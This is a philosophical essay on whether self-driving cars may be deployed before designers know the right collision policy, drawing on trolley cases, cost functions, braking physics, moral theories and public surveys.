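# Crash dilemmas and self-driving cars: must designers know the right answer before deployment?

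## Crash dilemmas and the argument against deployment

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate with no person at the controls. Its makers hope it will crash less often than human drivers do, but it will still crash sometimes, because it is heavy, moves fast and shares the road with pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers whose movements nobody can fully predict. In some of those crashes, the software can influence who is harmed. Philosophy journals began publishing papers on this problem in 2014, according to Nyholm's *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (2018). Streetsblog's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) lists it among the questions that heads of self-driving companies hear most often. Some critics conclude that if designers cannot know whom a car should hit when it must hit someone, the car should stay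 off the road.

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, describe a self-driving car with five passengers. A heavy truck suddenly leaves its lane and comes at them head-on. The car's software calculates that a collision would kill all five, and that the only way to avoid it is to swerve right onto the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. This would most likely kill him.

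A smaller version of the case, with one person in the car and one pedestrian on the pavement, is more useful. The car can brake in its lane, leaving the occupant to take whatever impact is left, or swerve and probably hit the pedestrian. Reducing five people to one removes the easiest argument for swerving, that it saves more people. The remaining question is whether a car may move a danger from its occupant to someone who was only walking past.

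A crash dilemma is a situation in which every action open to the car risks serious harm to someone, and different actions put different people at risk. Nyholm treats the second condition as the basic reason why programming a car for crashes is an ethical choice, since there is nothing to choose when only one course is open to the car. Most crashes are not dilemmas in this sense. Nyholm's *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023) describes two early deaths. In 2016 a man died when his Tesla, in "autopilot" mode, drove into a white truck that its sensors had not properly distinguished from the bright sky, and in 2018 an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. In both cases the car failed to avoid a single obstacle, and there was no choice between victims.

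### What the software does

A self-driving car's sensors detect the truck and the pedestrian, and software estimates the position and speed of each. Other software predicts where each will be over the next few seconds. The planner then compares different combinations of braking and steering and chooses the car's path and speed. The system repeats these steps many times a second, both in emergencies and on an empty road.

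That process includes the car's collision policy, which is whatever in the software determines how the car acts in a crash dilemma. The policy may be a written rule, such as never to mount the pavement, a set of numerical weights that penalize some paths more than others, or a pattern that a neural network has learned from recorded driving. With a neural network, developers cannot simply write in a rule and can only train the network on examples of people following it, as the self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton explains in Robohub's *Letting policymakers handle the trolley problem* (2016). Engineers can also set a collision policy without having victims in mind. If they heavily penalize leaving the lane because of how ordinary traffic works, the car will brake in front of the truck and spare the pedestrian. The engineers will have chosen between the occupant and the pedestrian, perhaps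 without noticing.

Much of the difficulty in the truck case comes from uncertainty about the facts. The software can only estimate the truck's speed and path, and the truck may carry a load of unknown weight. Its driver may steer back into her lane, or brake half a second before the impact and greatly reduce its force. The road may be slippery. The occupant's chances of survival depend on age, health and whether they are wearing a seat belt, and the pedestrian may jump clear. Nyholm and Smids go through these unknowns to show how much the real decision differs from a textbook choice between two certain deaths.

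Engineers handle such unknowns by calculating expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that braking has a 40 per cent chance of killing the occupant and poses no danger to the pedestrian, while swerving has a 10 per cent chance of killing the pedestrian and no chance of killing the occupant. If only deaths count, the expected harm is 0.4 deaths for braking and 0.1 for swerving. Better sensors would make these estimates more accurate, but they would not settle whether it is right to put a 10 per cent risk of death on the pedestrian to spare the occupant a 40 per cent risk. Someone who knows every fact and still cannot answer that question is morally uncertain, meaning they do not know which moral view is true.

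How cleanly the moral question can be separated from the factual one is disputed. The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed asking first which acts would be wrong if we knew all the relevant facts, and only then how to act under risk. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, rejects that order. A city that builds a stadium accepts a small chance that a worker will die. Its planners debate how much to spend on safety, not whether an afternoon's sport is worth a life, so the risk is part of what they are judging. Davnall seems right. Many people who would refuse to hit the pedestrian if it meant certain death might accept a 1 per cent chance of killing him to save five passengers, as Nyholm and Smids suggest, so the moral answer can change with the probabilities. The distinction survives in a weaker form, because measurement can resolve only some of a designer's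 uncertainty.

### Older versions of the case

The dilemma is nearly as old as the car. In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler described a driver who can no longer stop in time but can still steer, and who will kill someone whether he goes straight, left or right. Kohler wrote that a court may "certainly not" punish the driver for killing one person when another would have died had he not steered. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) discusses this case alongside a similar one from 1951, in which the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car from a full passenger train and kills three workers on a siding. Welzel did not think the official culpable either.

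Both men were judging a single act by one person after the event (ex post), whereas a designer has to judge before the event (ex ante) and in the form of a general rule. Kirchmair warns against treating the first kind of judgment as if it settled the second. A court may be right to acquit a driver who swerved, but that does not prove that engineers should build cars that swerve.

The most famous ancestor of the crash dilemma comes from Foot (1967), *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on the first and one on the second. She compared him with a judge who can stop a murderous riot, and so save five hostages, only by framing and executing an innocent man. Nearly everyone says the driver should steer towards the one, but nearly everyone is appalled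 at the idea of the judge framing the innocent man. Foot explained the difference by arguing that the driver will injure someone whatever he does, and so should do the least injury he can, whereas the judge would be injuring one person to aid others, and our duty to aid people is less strict than our duty not to injure them. Judith Jarvis Thomson later named the puzzle the trolley problem, and added a bystander at a switch and a large man on a footbridge, whose body would stop the trolley if someone pushed him off. In the strict sense, the trolley problem is to start from people's verdicts on such cases and explain why they accept the killing in one and reject it in another.

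Foot's answer does not apply neatly to the truck case. The truck endangers the occupant, so swerving looks rather like the judge's act, injuring one person for the sake of another. Yet the car is also carrying its passenger towards the collision, which could count as an injury too. With one life on each side, "do the least injury" does not settle the choice. Foot noted that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would die, since he might find a foothold and cling on. She could set this uncertainty aside for her question, but a car designer has to account for it.

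Frances Kamm came closer to the designer's position in 1996 with a thought experiment about a self-driving ambulance, which Nyholm retells. Somebody must program the ambulance in advance either always to prioritize getting to the hospital quickly, even if that means running into pedestrians, or never to do so. The philosopher Jason Millar later published the tunnel problem in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). In it, you are riding in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road. Just before a narrow tunnel, a child runs out, trips and lies in the way. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you.

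Millar thought that such cases have no correct answer that designers could apply everywhere, and that any answer they picked would be arbitrary. He proposed letting the person in the car choose, much as a patient chooses whether to accept treatment. The comparison is weaker for the truck case than for the tunnel, because an occupant who sets his car to swerve risks the pedestrian's life, whereas a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks his own.

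### The specification argument

The case against deployment is called the specification argument here because it depends on what designers would have to specify. Its steps, in order, are as follows.

1. A car needs a collision policy before it drives.
2. Nobody knows which collision policy is right.
3. Nobody may deploy a machine with a life-and-death policy that nobody knows to be right.

Therefore, nobody may deploy the car.

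The argument combines claims from different writers, some of whom would reject its conclusion. Davnall finds it plausible that releasing self-driving cars without exhaustive debate and robust conclusions is "fundamentally irresponsible", but argues that hard braking in a straight line removes the dilemma in crashes involving a single vehicle. Millar, in his Robohub essay, wrote that designers must overcome ethical design barriers before the cars reach the general market, but also warned against demanding so much that society loses the benefits. According to Ethics Alarms' *Self-Driving Car Ethics* (2017), Wayne Simpson of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog doubted that anyone would ever solve these and other problems well enough to make the cars viable.

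Premise 1 is hard to deny, since a planner that meets the truck will do something, and so every car has a policy. American regulators took the same view early on. The 2016 federal guidance, as quoted in Jalopnik's *Government's Self-Driving Car Rules Don't Say When Your Car Should Kill You*, stated that in a dilemma the car's programming "will have a significant influence over the outcome for each individual involved". Handing control to the occupant when a crash looms would not work, because people take too long to turn their attention back to the road, and the truck case allows only a fraction of a second. The rarity of crash dilemmas affects how much the policy matters, but not whether the car has one. Templeton guesses in his Robohub article that a real choice of victim arises about once in 100 billion miles, or some 30 times a year in the United States, though he admits that he does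 not know. Stanford CIS (2015), the blog of a law and technology centre, likewise expresses the hope that such choices will be remarkably rare once the cars are good enough to replace human drivers, and recommends driving carefully enough that most never come up.

The evidence for premise 2 is mostly that people still disagree about the right answer, and even the German government's ethics commission concluded in 2017 that nobody could program such decisions in an ethically unquestionable way. Millar thinks nobody knows the right answer because there isn't one. Roger Crisp, writing in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem*, prefers the simpler view that there is a right answer but we don't know it. This difference matters little to premise 2 but a great deal to the conclusion, because a ban that lasts until someone works out the answer could end one day if Crisp is right but would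 be permanent if Millar is.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. One reason to accept it is that designers have months or years to think, while a driver in an emergency has no time, a difference that the philosopher Patrick Lin describes as one of premeditation. Designers' errors are therefore harder to excuse, and they are repeated in every car built to the same design. The Moral Machine researchers, who ran a very large online survey about self-driving cars, made a related point in a passage quoted by KQED, writing that a "global conversation" should come before we let cars make ethical decisions. But consultation is a far weaker requirement than the knowledge that premise 3 demands.

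None of the argument's three premises mentions how safe the car is. If they are true, they rule out a car that would prevent nine road deaths in ten as well as one that crashes as often as a drunk driver. Stanford CIS instead framed deployment as a balance between caution and urgency in a country where tens of thousands of people die on the roads each year. Accepting premise 3 as it stands means accepting that no number of lives saved could make up for not knowing the right collision policy.

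Defenders of deployment usually answer by pointing to human drivers. States license people who have no known or programmed rule for crash dilemmas and who, as Templeton wrote for Robohub, "go with their gut" in the moment. With this human-driver reply, defenders dispute premise 3 but not premises 1 and 2. They ask why not knowing whom to hit should disqualify a machine from driving when it does not disqualify a person.

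## Working out what a designer has to specify

Every self-driving car has some collision policy, and in that sense premise 1 of the specification argument is true. But critics of self-driving cars usually mean something more demanding, that a designer must decide in advance whom the car will hit. Several philosophers and engineers deny that anyone has to make this decision. If they are right, nobody can fault designers for not knowing the right answer.

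### Three routes into the software

An explicit rule can be as simple as never mounting the pavement. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) describes a more elaborate one proposed by the philosopher Derek Leben. The software estimates everyone's chance of survival under each action open to the car, then picks the action whose lowest chance is highest. On the invented numbers used earlier, the lowest chance is the occupant's 60 per cent if the car brakes and the pedestrian's 90 per cent if it swerves, so the car would swerve. Anyone can read such a rule and argue with it, but it works only as well as the estimates it relies on.

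A planner can also do without a rule for each situation. It gives every candidate path a score, called its cost, and takes the cheapest. The formula for that score is the cost function. A very simple one might be:

cost = 100 × expected deaths + P, if the path mounts the pavement

Here P is the penalty that the engineers choose for mounting the kerb, and the car takes the option with the lower total penalty. Braking, with 0.4 expected deaths, has a total of 40. Swerving, with 0.1, has a total of 10 + P. The car therefore brakes if P is 50 and swerves if P is 20. The two options tie when P is 30, so engineers who choose that value treat mounting the kerb as equal to 0.3 expected deaths.

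A real cost function would have many more terms, and they can conflict. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, gives the example of saving energy and keeping passengers comfortable. Engineers have to rank such objectives or decide how much of one to give up for another, and the mathematical method they choose favours some kinds of driving over others.

The third route is learning. Developers give a neural network many examples, or let it practise and score the results, and the network adjusts itself until its output is close to what they want. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, compare this to training a dog. A trainer can't wire a dog's brain to respond to "sit", so they lift a treat over the dog's nose to make it sit naturally, reward it, and add the word after many repetitions. A trained network's response to an oncoming truck likewise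 comes from its examples and scoring.

Developers have moved a good deal of planning from hand-written code to learned models over the past decade. They can also combine the three routes. A network can propose several paths, a cost function can rank them, and a hand-written check can reject any that cross a kerb. Such a car's collision policy is spread across all three parts, and an engineer who works on only one of them may not know what the policy is.

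### What a car does when nobody has prepared it

Developers can't avoid the question by leaving crash dilemmas out, because the car will still act in some way when one occurs. If nobody thinks to include the pavement penalty in the simple cost function above, P is zero, swerving scores 10 and braking scores 40, so the car mounts the pavement. A network trained only on ordinary driving would more likely brake in its lane, since hardly anyone in its examples drives over a kerb, but nobody could be sure of that before testing it. Roff points out that nothing guarantees how a learning system will act in a situation unlike any in its training.

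Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers arguing about how much of a car's training data should show unavoidable accidents. One wants none, because such accidents are very rare and training for them could make the car worse at ordinary driving, or even get it into more accidents. The other wants half, because the car must do the right thing when it matters most. Basl and Behrends observe that this argument about the make-up of a dataset is already an ethical one.

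They then suppose that both programmers want to save as many lives as possible. The first programmer may still be right. If a training set without crash scenes prevents 100 more deaths in ordinary traffic and causes five more in dilemmas (the numbers are invented), anyone who cares only about lives saved should choose it, even if the resulting car sometimes veers into five people to spare one. Designers choose for the whole range of situations at once, so a verdict about a single case does not translate directly into an instruction for a car in a similar-looking case. This is a good objection to copying answers from trolley cases into software, but not to premise 1, since the first programmer's car has a collision policy too.

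Some features enter a policy without anyone choosing them. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, distinguishes three sources. Sensors detect small objects less easily, which puts children at higher risk than adults. Training data may contain too few examples of some groups of people. Developers who optimise for average performance may never notice these differences unless they break their test results down, for instance by body size or skin tone. Better engineering can reduce the gap but not close it. Hölzer concludes that policymakers have to say how much such unequal treatment they will accept.

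### Whether a careful car can meet a dilemma

Another reply to premise 1 is that a well-designed car never gets into a dilemma. David Twohig, a former employee of the robotaxi company Waymo, takes this view in *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (August 2026), published by the French car magazine Caradisiac. He calls the car that must choose a victim a myth, because in theory a self-driving car would always be able to prevent the accident. The magazine adds a doubtful "Vraiment?" ("Really?"). *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024) described carmakers as still grappling with these dilemmas.

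Twohig's claim is plausible for hazards that a car drives into. Software can keep the car slow enough to stop within the distance that its sensors show to be clear, and can slow it further beside parked vans that might hide a child. But the truck drives into the car. On an ordinary two-way road it passes within a couple of metres, and it could cross over and hit the car even if the car had slowed down or stopped.

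The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has a subtler version of the argument. In the Justice Everywhere interview *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, he calls it a mistake to approach unavoidable crashes as instances of the trolley problem. One of his reasons, which Keeling reports, is that a dilemma requires both a collision the car cannot avoid and enough control to choose between collisions, and these rarely occur together. A car moving too fast to stop probably has too little control to choose.

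This argument works well when the car's own speed is the only source of danger, but a second vehicle can add danger without reducing the car's control. A car travelling at 30 km/h has plenty of control, yet a truck coming the other way at 80 km/h can still kill its occupant. Keeling cites a similar example from the earlier literature, in which a bus swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge and the car can hit either the bus or the side of the bridge. Himmelreich's point therefore suggests that dilemmas are rarer, but not that they never happen. According to a calculation in Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?*, even one every 12 billion miles would mean about 1,000 a year worldwide.

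Julian De Freitas and colleagues doubt that software could recognize a dilemma if one occurred. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* argues that such cases are "too contrived to be of practical use" and should not inform engineering or policy, partly because, according to *How Safe Are Driverless Cars?*, a dilemma is virtually impossible to perceive. To apply a rule such as "in a dilemma, spare the larger group", software would have to establish that every path leads to serious harm, count the people on each path, and then steer accurately enough to hit the smaller group.

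Other writers give reasons to agree. Hölzer writes that current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, and sometimes get the number of people wrong. Davnall explains that counting is hard because a car's sensors view a crowd from the side, so the people in front hide the people behind. Any information about who those people are would have to come from government databases or devices that pedestrians carry, and the car would have to collect it on everyone all the time, since a crash leaves no time for a search. Richer pedestrians might find ways to fake their data.

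These difficulties are a serious problem for any rule that first has to recognise a dilemma, but a much less serious one for a cost function, which compares paths in the same way whether or not all of them are bad. In the truck case, the planner can calculate a cost of 40 for one path and 60 for another without classifying the situation as a dilemma.

Roff objects to treating the problem as a single decision. A trolley case involves one choice with known results, whereas a car makes a long sequence of choices with incomplete information. In 2018 she expected developers to rely increasingly on a mathematical model called a partially observable Markov decision process. In this model the software can't observe the true state of the road directly, so it keeps a "belief", a set of probabilities over the states the road might be in, and updates it with every new observation. A policy assigns an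 action to each belief. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less than immediate ones. Exact solutions usually take too much computing, so engineers use approximations, which may miss the best action.

On this account, the truck case has no single moment of choice. When the truck first drifts towards the line, its driver is probably inattentive and will probably correct. The planner might slow the car a little, which has almost no downside and gives it more time to observe. A few tenths of a second later, the probabilities and the options have changed, partly because the car slowed. Much of the outcome is already settled by the time the situation is recognisable as a dilemma.

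That describes driving more accurately than the textbook case does, but designers still have to choose the reward. Roff acknowledges that "the math cannot help" unless developers already know the right answer, because the software optimises only what they tell it to. She finds it absurd to treat the car as having moral duties, but reasonable to question the engineers who chose its objectives. Her account therefore doesn't refute premise 1, but it changes what designers must specify, from the car's choice at the moment of the crash to the reward that governs every moment before it.

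### Braking against swerving

Davnall argues for braking in a straight line, which would give designers a policy that doesn't require ranking victims. She quotes Andrew Chatham, a Google engineer, who said in 2016 that "the answer is almost always 'slam on the brakes'". Her explanation for this has to do with tyres.

A rolling tyre grips the road better than a sliding one, but it starts to slide if the force on it is too great. Braking and steering both add to that force, so a car that steers hard must brake less or risk a skid. A skidding car is hard for others to predict, and it may spin and strike something with its side, which protects its occupants least. According to figures Davnall cites, 3 per cent of drivers die in frontal impacts at 30 mph and 25 per cent die in side impacts. At 40 mph the figures are 17 and 85 per cent.

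A rough calculation shows how much braking a swerve costs. Treat the car as a point mass, a dot with weight but no length or width. It travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and its tyres can accelerate it by at most 8 m/s² in any direction. If it uses all its grip to brake, its stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 13.9² / 16 ≈ 12 metres.

If it uses all its grip to move sideways, the time it needs to shift by two metres is

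√(2 × 2 / 8) ≈ 0.7 seconds.

In that time it travels 9.8 metres with its forward speed still at 50 km/h. Braking over the same distance would have slowed it to about 21.5 km/h and removed four-fifths of its kinetic energy.

If a person is in the lane more than 12 metres away, the car can brake to a stop before reaching her. If she is less than 9.8 metres away and the car swerves, it will still hit her, at full speed. Swerving is better only in the 2.2 metres between those distances, where a braking car would hit her at 21.5 km/h or less. In a study that Davnall cites, a pedestrian's risk of death was more than five times as high at 50 km/h as at 30.

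The model leaves out many things, and most of the omissions make swerving look better than it is. A real car has width, takes time to rotate and leans on its outer wheels. It also has to straighten up again, because the dot is moving sideways at 20 km/h at the end of the two-metre shift, towards whoever is on the pavement. The model has no kerb or loose gravel, and it ignores the delay before the car reacts, which lengthens both manoeuvres.

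Two further points favour steering. Braking and steering forces act at right angles, so a car that uses half its grip for steering keeps about 87 per cent for braking. In the model, such a car moves two metres aside within 10.4 metres of road while slowing to 25 km/h. Stopping distance also grows with the square of the speed, while swerving distance grows only in proportion to it, so at 100 km/h a car in the model needs 48 metres to stop and less than 20 to move aside. Davnall's conclusion is very well supported for city streets, but on a motorway it depends much more on the danger of skidding and spinning, which the model does not include.

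It also depends on there being only one vehicle. Davnall calls the truck case perhaps the most difficult problem of its kind, because braking does little about a heavy vehicle moving under its own power. If the car and truck are each travelling at 50 km/h, they approach each other at 100 km/h, and even if the car stops completely, the truck still approaches it at 50 km/h. She allows that it may be safer for the car to mount the pavement and stop there if it has enough distance and the kerb is low. On a narrow or crowded street, the car may have nowhere to go. She still thinks braking is unlikely to make things worse, since it gives the truck driver more room to correct and leaves the car better able to turn.

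Hölzer also recommends braking as the default. Besides the physical advantages of braking, other road users expect it and traffic law generally supports it. But a default is still a policy about who bears the risk. In the truck case, braking in the lane protects the pedestrian and leaves the occupant in danger. That may well be the right result, but it needs a justification other than tyre grip.

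### Deciding well and explaining what is right

Keeling defends trolley cases against several of these critics, and his defence helps show what kind of reason designers need. One objection is that the cases will never happen. Keeling replies that physicists use the ideal gas law although no ideal gas exists. The law isolates the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, which holds well enough in real gases. Similarly, a trolley case isolates one feature of an action so that we can see whether that feature makes a moral difference.

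He applies this to a claim by De Freitas and two colleagues that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. Imagine a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could accelerate into him, killing him and deflecting the motorcycle, or brake and let the crowd be struck. If harm were all that mattered, the car would have to ram the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks that this demands too much, and most readers will probably agree. Even if nobody expects such an accident, the example shows that something besides the amount of harm must count. Keeling suggests the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

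Another objection is that trolley cases leave out the risk involved in real crashes. Keeling answers with the standard formula for expected utility, which works like expected harm but can count things other than harm. Sensors and predictions provide the probabilities for this formula but not the values, which the imagined cases are meant to help with.

In the truck case, suppose a designer holds that killing a pedestrian is k times as bad as letting the truck kill the occupant. Braking then has an expected harm of 0.4 and swerving 0.1 × k, so swerving is better as long as k is below 4. The designer may conclude from trolley cases that k is greater than 1, but she is much less likely to learn from them whether it is 3 or 5, and under risk the decision depends on that difference. Keeling is right that the values have to be settled first by ethical reasoning, but cases with certain outcomes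 mostly support only a ranking of harms, and a planner needs to know how much worse one harm is than another.

Keeling's most useful reply is to the objection that a moral principle is useless if engineers train networks instead of writing rules. He borrows a distinction from the debate about utilitarianism, the view that right actions are those that produce the most good. A decision procedure is a method for deciding what to do, while a criterion of rightness is an account of what makes an action right. A utilitarian can hold that only good results make actions right and still advise people to be grateful and kind without calculating, because constant calculation produces worse results.

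Leben's survival rule is a decision procedure for cars. Keeling concedes that critics are right to reject such procedures, because the procedures assume knowledge that no car has and fit badly with the way engineers build the software. A criterion of rightness avoids both problems because the car never has to apply it. Engineers, philosophers and others affected by the design use it when they choose training data, penalties and tests. Basl and Behrends' first programmer uses one this way when she accepts a principle about saving lives and concludes from it that the car should have no special training for crashes.

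The same distinction clarifies the case for braking. "Brake in a straight line" is a decision procedure. One designer may adopt it because it saves the most lives over millions of journeys, and another because a car should not bring its own dangers onto the pavement. They would build identical cars for the city, but they might disagree about the motorway, or about a truck case with five passengers, where the procedure needs either an exception or a reason for not having one.

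Himmelreich also objects that the whole question belongs to politics. He argues that people disagree deeply about morality, so society needs a fair compromise, and no philosopher's solution will win broad acceptance. Keeling agrees that a policy needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough, because the public might settle on something immoral. Who is right makes no difference to premise 1, because a compromise also has to end up as a rule, a weight or a set of training examples.

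### Sharing out risk

A minute earlier, the truck is still in its own lane, and the car is about to pass between it and a cyclist riding ahead on the right. Every ten centimetres the car moves left gives the cyclist more room but brings the car's occupant closer to the truck. The car could instead wait behind the cyclist, but that takes longer and may tempt the driver behind to overtake. The planner is already dividing risk between the people on the road, even though nobody is about to die.

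Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that self-driving cars constantly shift risk between people in regular traffic, whether or not their designers intend it, and that simple rules like "hitting the brakes" do not avoid this. Braking also shifts risk. Davnall describes a car with a large truck close behind it when a tarpaulin blows into its path. A full emergency stop protects whatever may be ahead but puts the occupant at risk of being hit by the truck. She asks whether a car should ever brake less hard to protect the people inside it or behind it, and finds no easy answer.

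A car could have a good safety record and still divide risk unacceptably. Hölzer warns that a system designed to minimise total crashes could shift danger from car occupants to pedestrians and cyclists. A city might then have fewer deaths overall but more cyclists killed. Even De Freitas, who wants dilemmas kept out of engineering, accepts that developers have a moral task. *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, by De Freitas, Censi and colleagues, describes this task as giving complex systems "ethically acceptable behavior".

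Designers therefore do not need a list of whom to hit, and they could not make a car follow one reliably. They do have to decide how close the car may pass to a cyclist, how much it slows beside a row of parked vans, and how large a risk it may put on a pedestrian to reduce a larger one to its occupant. The last decision determines what the car does in the truck case, and the others arise on almost every journey. If premise 3 applies to questions of this kind, it rules out deploying a car whose designers do not know the right answers, even for journeys on which nothing goes wrong.

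## Looking for the right answer in ethics, surveys and expert reports

Premise 2 of the specification argument is that nobody knows which collision policy is right. A designer who doubts this can look for the answer in moral philosophy, public surveys and official expert reports. All three offer some guidance on the truck case, but the guidance conflicts.

### Three theories applied to the truck

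Harm minimisation is the easiest theory to apply. The car takes the action with the lowest expected harm, counting everyone equally. On the invented numbers used so far, braking means 0.4 expected deaths and swerving 0.1, so the car swerves. If the estimates are good, no other policy would lose fewer lives over many such crashes. But under this theory, it does not matter that the pedestrian was in no danger until the car turned towards him.

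Leben's survival rule, set out in *Ethics for Robots*, has the car pick the action that makes the lowest survival chance anyone faces as high as possible. The rule draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would agree to if they did not know what position they would occupy in society. Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, a principle philosophers call maximin. In Leben's version, if two actions tie, the software compares the next-lowest chances, and if every comparison ties, it chooses at random.

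A blog post, *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), works through an example. Four pedestrians stumble into the road in front of a car with one passenger. If the car brakes, it hits the pedestrians, and each has a 5 per cent chance of surviving. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1 per cent chance. In either case, everyone else has a 99 per cent chance. Under maximin the car brakes, because the worst-off people then have a 5 per cent chance of surviving instead of 1 per cent, even though this means about 3.8 expected deaths instead of about 1. If the 5 and 1 per cent chances were swapped, the car would swerve.

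Leben replies that the result may look less strange to someone who really does not know which of the five people they will be, and that any moral rule has odd results if followed consistently. The first reply is doubtful. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five has about a 24 per cent chance of surviving if the car brakes and 79 per cent if it swerves, so if they want to live they should prefer the swerve. The economist John Harsanyi made this kind of objection to Rawls's whole theory. Rawls answered that people choosing the basic institutions of a society cannot know their odds of ending up in any particular place, but in a crash with five people the odds are easy to work out.

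The rule also favours whoever is most fragile, so in a dilemma a passenger would benefit from riding in a flimsy car. The blog post plausibly calls this incentive overstated, since a sturdy car is safer in ordinary crashes.

The third theory builds on Foot's distinction between injuring people and failing to aid them, which philosophers often discuss as the difference between killing and letting die. With the numbers above, it favours braking only if killing the pedestrian is more than four times as bad as letting the truck kill the occupant.

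Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, reaches a policy of braking by considering where people are standing. In one case, seven people want to cross a road. The first runs and gets clear of the car's lane, five follow too late and are in its path, and the seventh stays on the pavement. The car cannot stop in time, but it can swerve right into the first runner or left into the person on the pavement. Either swerve would kill one person and save five, so someone who cares only about numbers should be indifferent between them, but swerving left seems clearly worse.

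Lawlor's explanation is that the pavement is a protected area. Cars often have good reason to cross the centre line, but hardly ever to mount the pavement at speed. He proposes that people are in a "safe space" unless they are somewhere they should not be, and that a car must not swerve into a safe space to reduce casualties. The inside of a legally driven car is also a safe space, so the car should not drive its passenger off a cliff to spare people who ran into the road. The rule limits what a car may do but does not oblige it to protect everyone in a safe space, so it need not ram a stray vehicle that is heading for the pavement.

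Lawlor then tests his view on a truck case with five passengers. Each passenger has a 36 per cent chance of dying if the car stays in its lane, while the pedestrian has a 1 per cent chance of dying if it swerves. Lawlor still thinks the car should not swerve, even though staying in its lane means 1.8 expected deaths and swerving means 0.01. He compares swerving to a surgeon's performing a procedure on a healthy man without his consent to save five patients. He argues that the surgeon may not do this even if the risk of killing the man is only 1 per cent.

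The comparison is weaker than Lawlor needs. The surgeon needs the healthy man's body, whereas the car would do better if the pavement were empty, and many philosophers think that using a person is worse than endangering them as a side effect. Lawlor accepts that the cases differ but leaves it to his opponents to show that the difference matters. He would also allow a swerve if the risk to the pedestrian were negligible, by which he means far less than 1 per cent, but he doesn't give the specific figure that a planner needs.

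The pattern of the theories' answers changes with the numbers. In the middle row of this table, the expected deaths from braking are still 0.4, but they are spread over five people, so the pedestrian now has more to lose than any one of them.

| Risk of death in the truck case | Harm minimisation | Leben's rule | Lawlor's safe spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One occupant 40%, or pedestrian 10% | Swerve | Swerve | Brake |
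| Five occupants 8% each, or pedestrian 10% | Swerve | Brake | Brake |
| Five occupants 36% each, or pedestrian 1% | Swerve | Swerve | Brake |

Engineers could build any of these cars, given good enough estimates, but the engineering does not favour one moral approach over another. In *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, de Moura, Chatila and Evans designed a system that estimates the harm to each type of road user once it detects a dilemma, and then gave it three policies to illustrate different moral approaches.

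### What trolley cases can teach

Philosophers usually try to settle such disagreements by checking each theory against people's reactions to particular cases. Königs argues in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars* (2022) that this method fails here. After more than fifty years, philosophers still have no widely accepted principle that explains why most people would divert the trolley but not push the large man off the footbridge. The psychologist Joshua Greene found that most people approve of flicking a switch to drop the man through a trapdoor, though it is hard to see how a trapdoor could make killing him acceptable.

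Königs concludes that our reactions to trolley cases probably depend on morally irrelevant details, and that our reactions to crash dilemmas are no more reliable. He doubts that realistic detail would help, because people reason badly about risk.

Königs recommends starting from more general principles. It is worse to kill many people than few, and worse to kill a person than to injure one. People who travel by car should not shift their risks onto pedestrians and cyclists, who have chosen a less dangerous way to get around. It is also more acceptable to endanger someone taking part in traffic than someone sitting outside a café. One objection is that such principles may only summarize our reactions to cases. Königs answers that even then, most of those reactions come from other parts of life, so a few confused ones about trolleys would make little difference.

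With one occupant and one pedestrian, the principle about shifting risks favours braking. With five occupants, the principle about killing fewer people favours swerving, and Königs does not say how to weigh the two principles. He admits that applying such principles takes "a good deal of skill and judgment". His criticism is weaker against Lawlor than against most people who argue from cases. Lawlor starts from a reaction to an imagined crash, but protecting the pavement also makes sense without that reaction, because people need somewhere to walk without watching every car.

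### Asking the public

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, instead asked people what they wanted. They ran six online surveys of Americans, whom they recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents each. *Science* published the results in 2016. *Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of the paper, gives a total of 1,928 participants.

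In the first survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, which varied the number of pedestrians from one to a hundred, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved. In the fourth, participants divided 100 points between different kinds of software. A car that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten people scored well, but one that swerved into one pedestrian to save another scored badly. The one-for-one swerve is the closest the surveys came to the truck case, and its low score suggests that people dislike moving a danger onto a bystander when it saves no lives overall.

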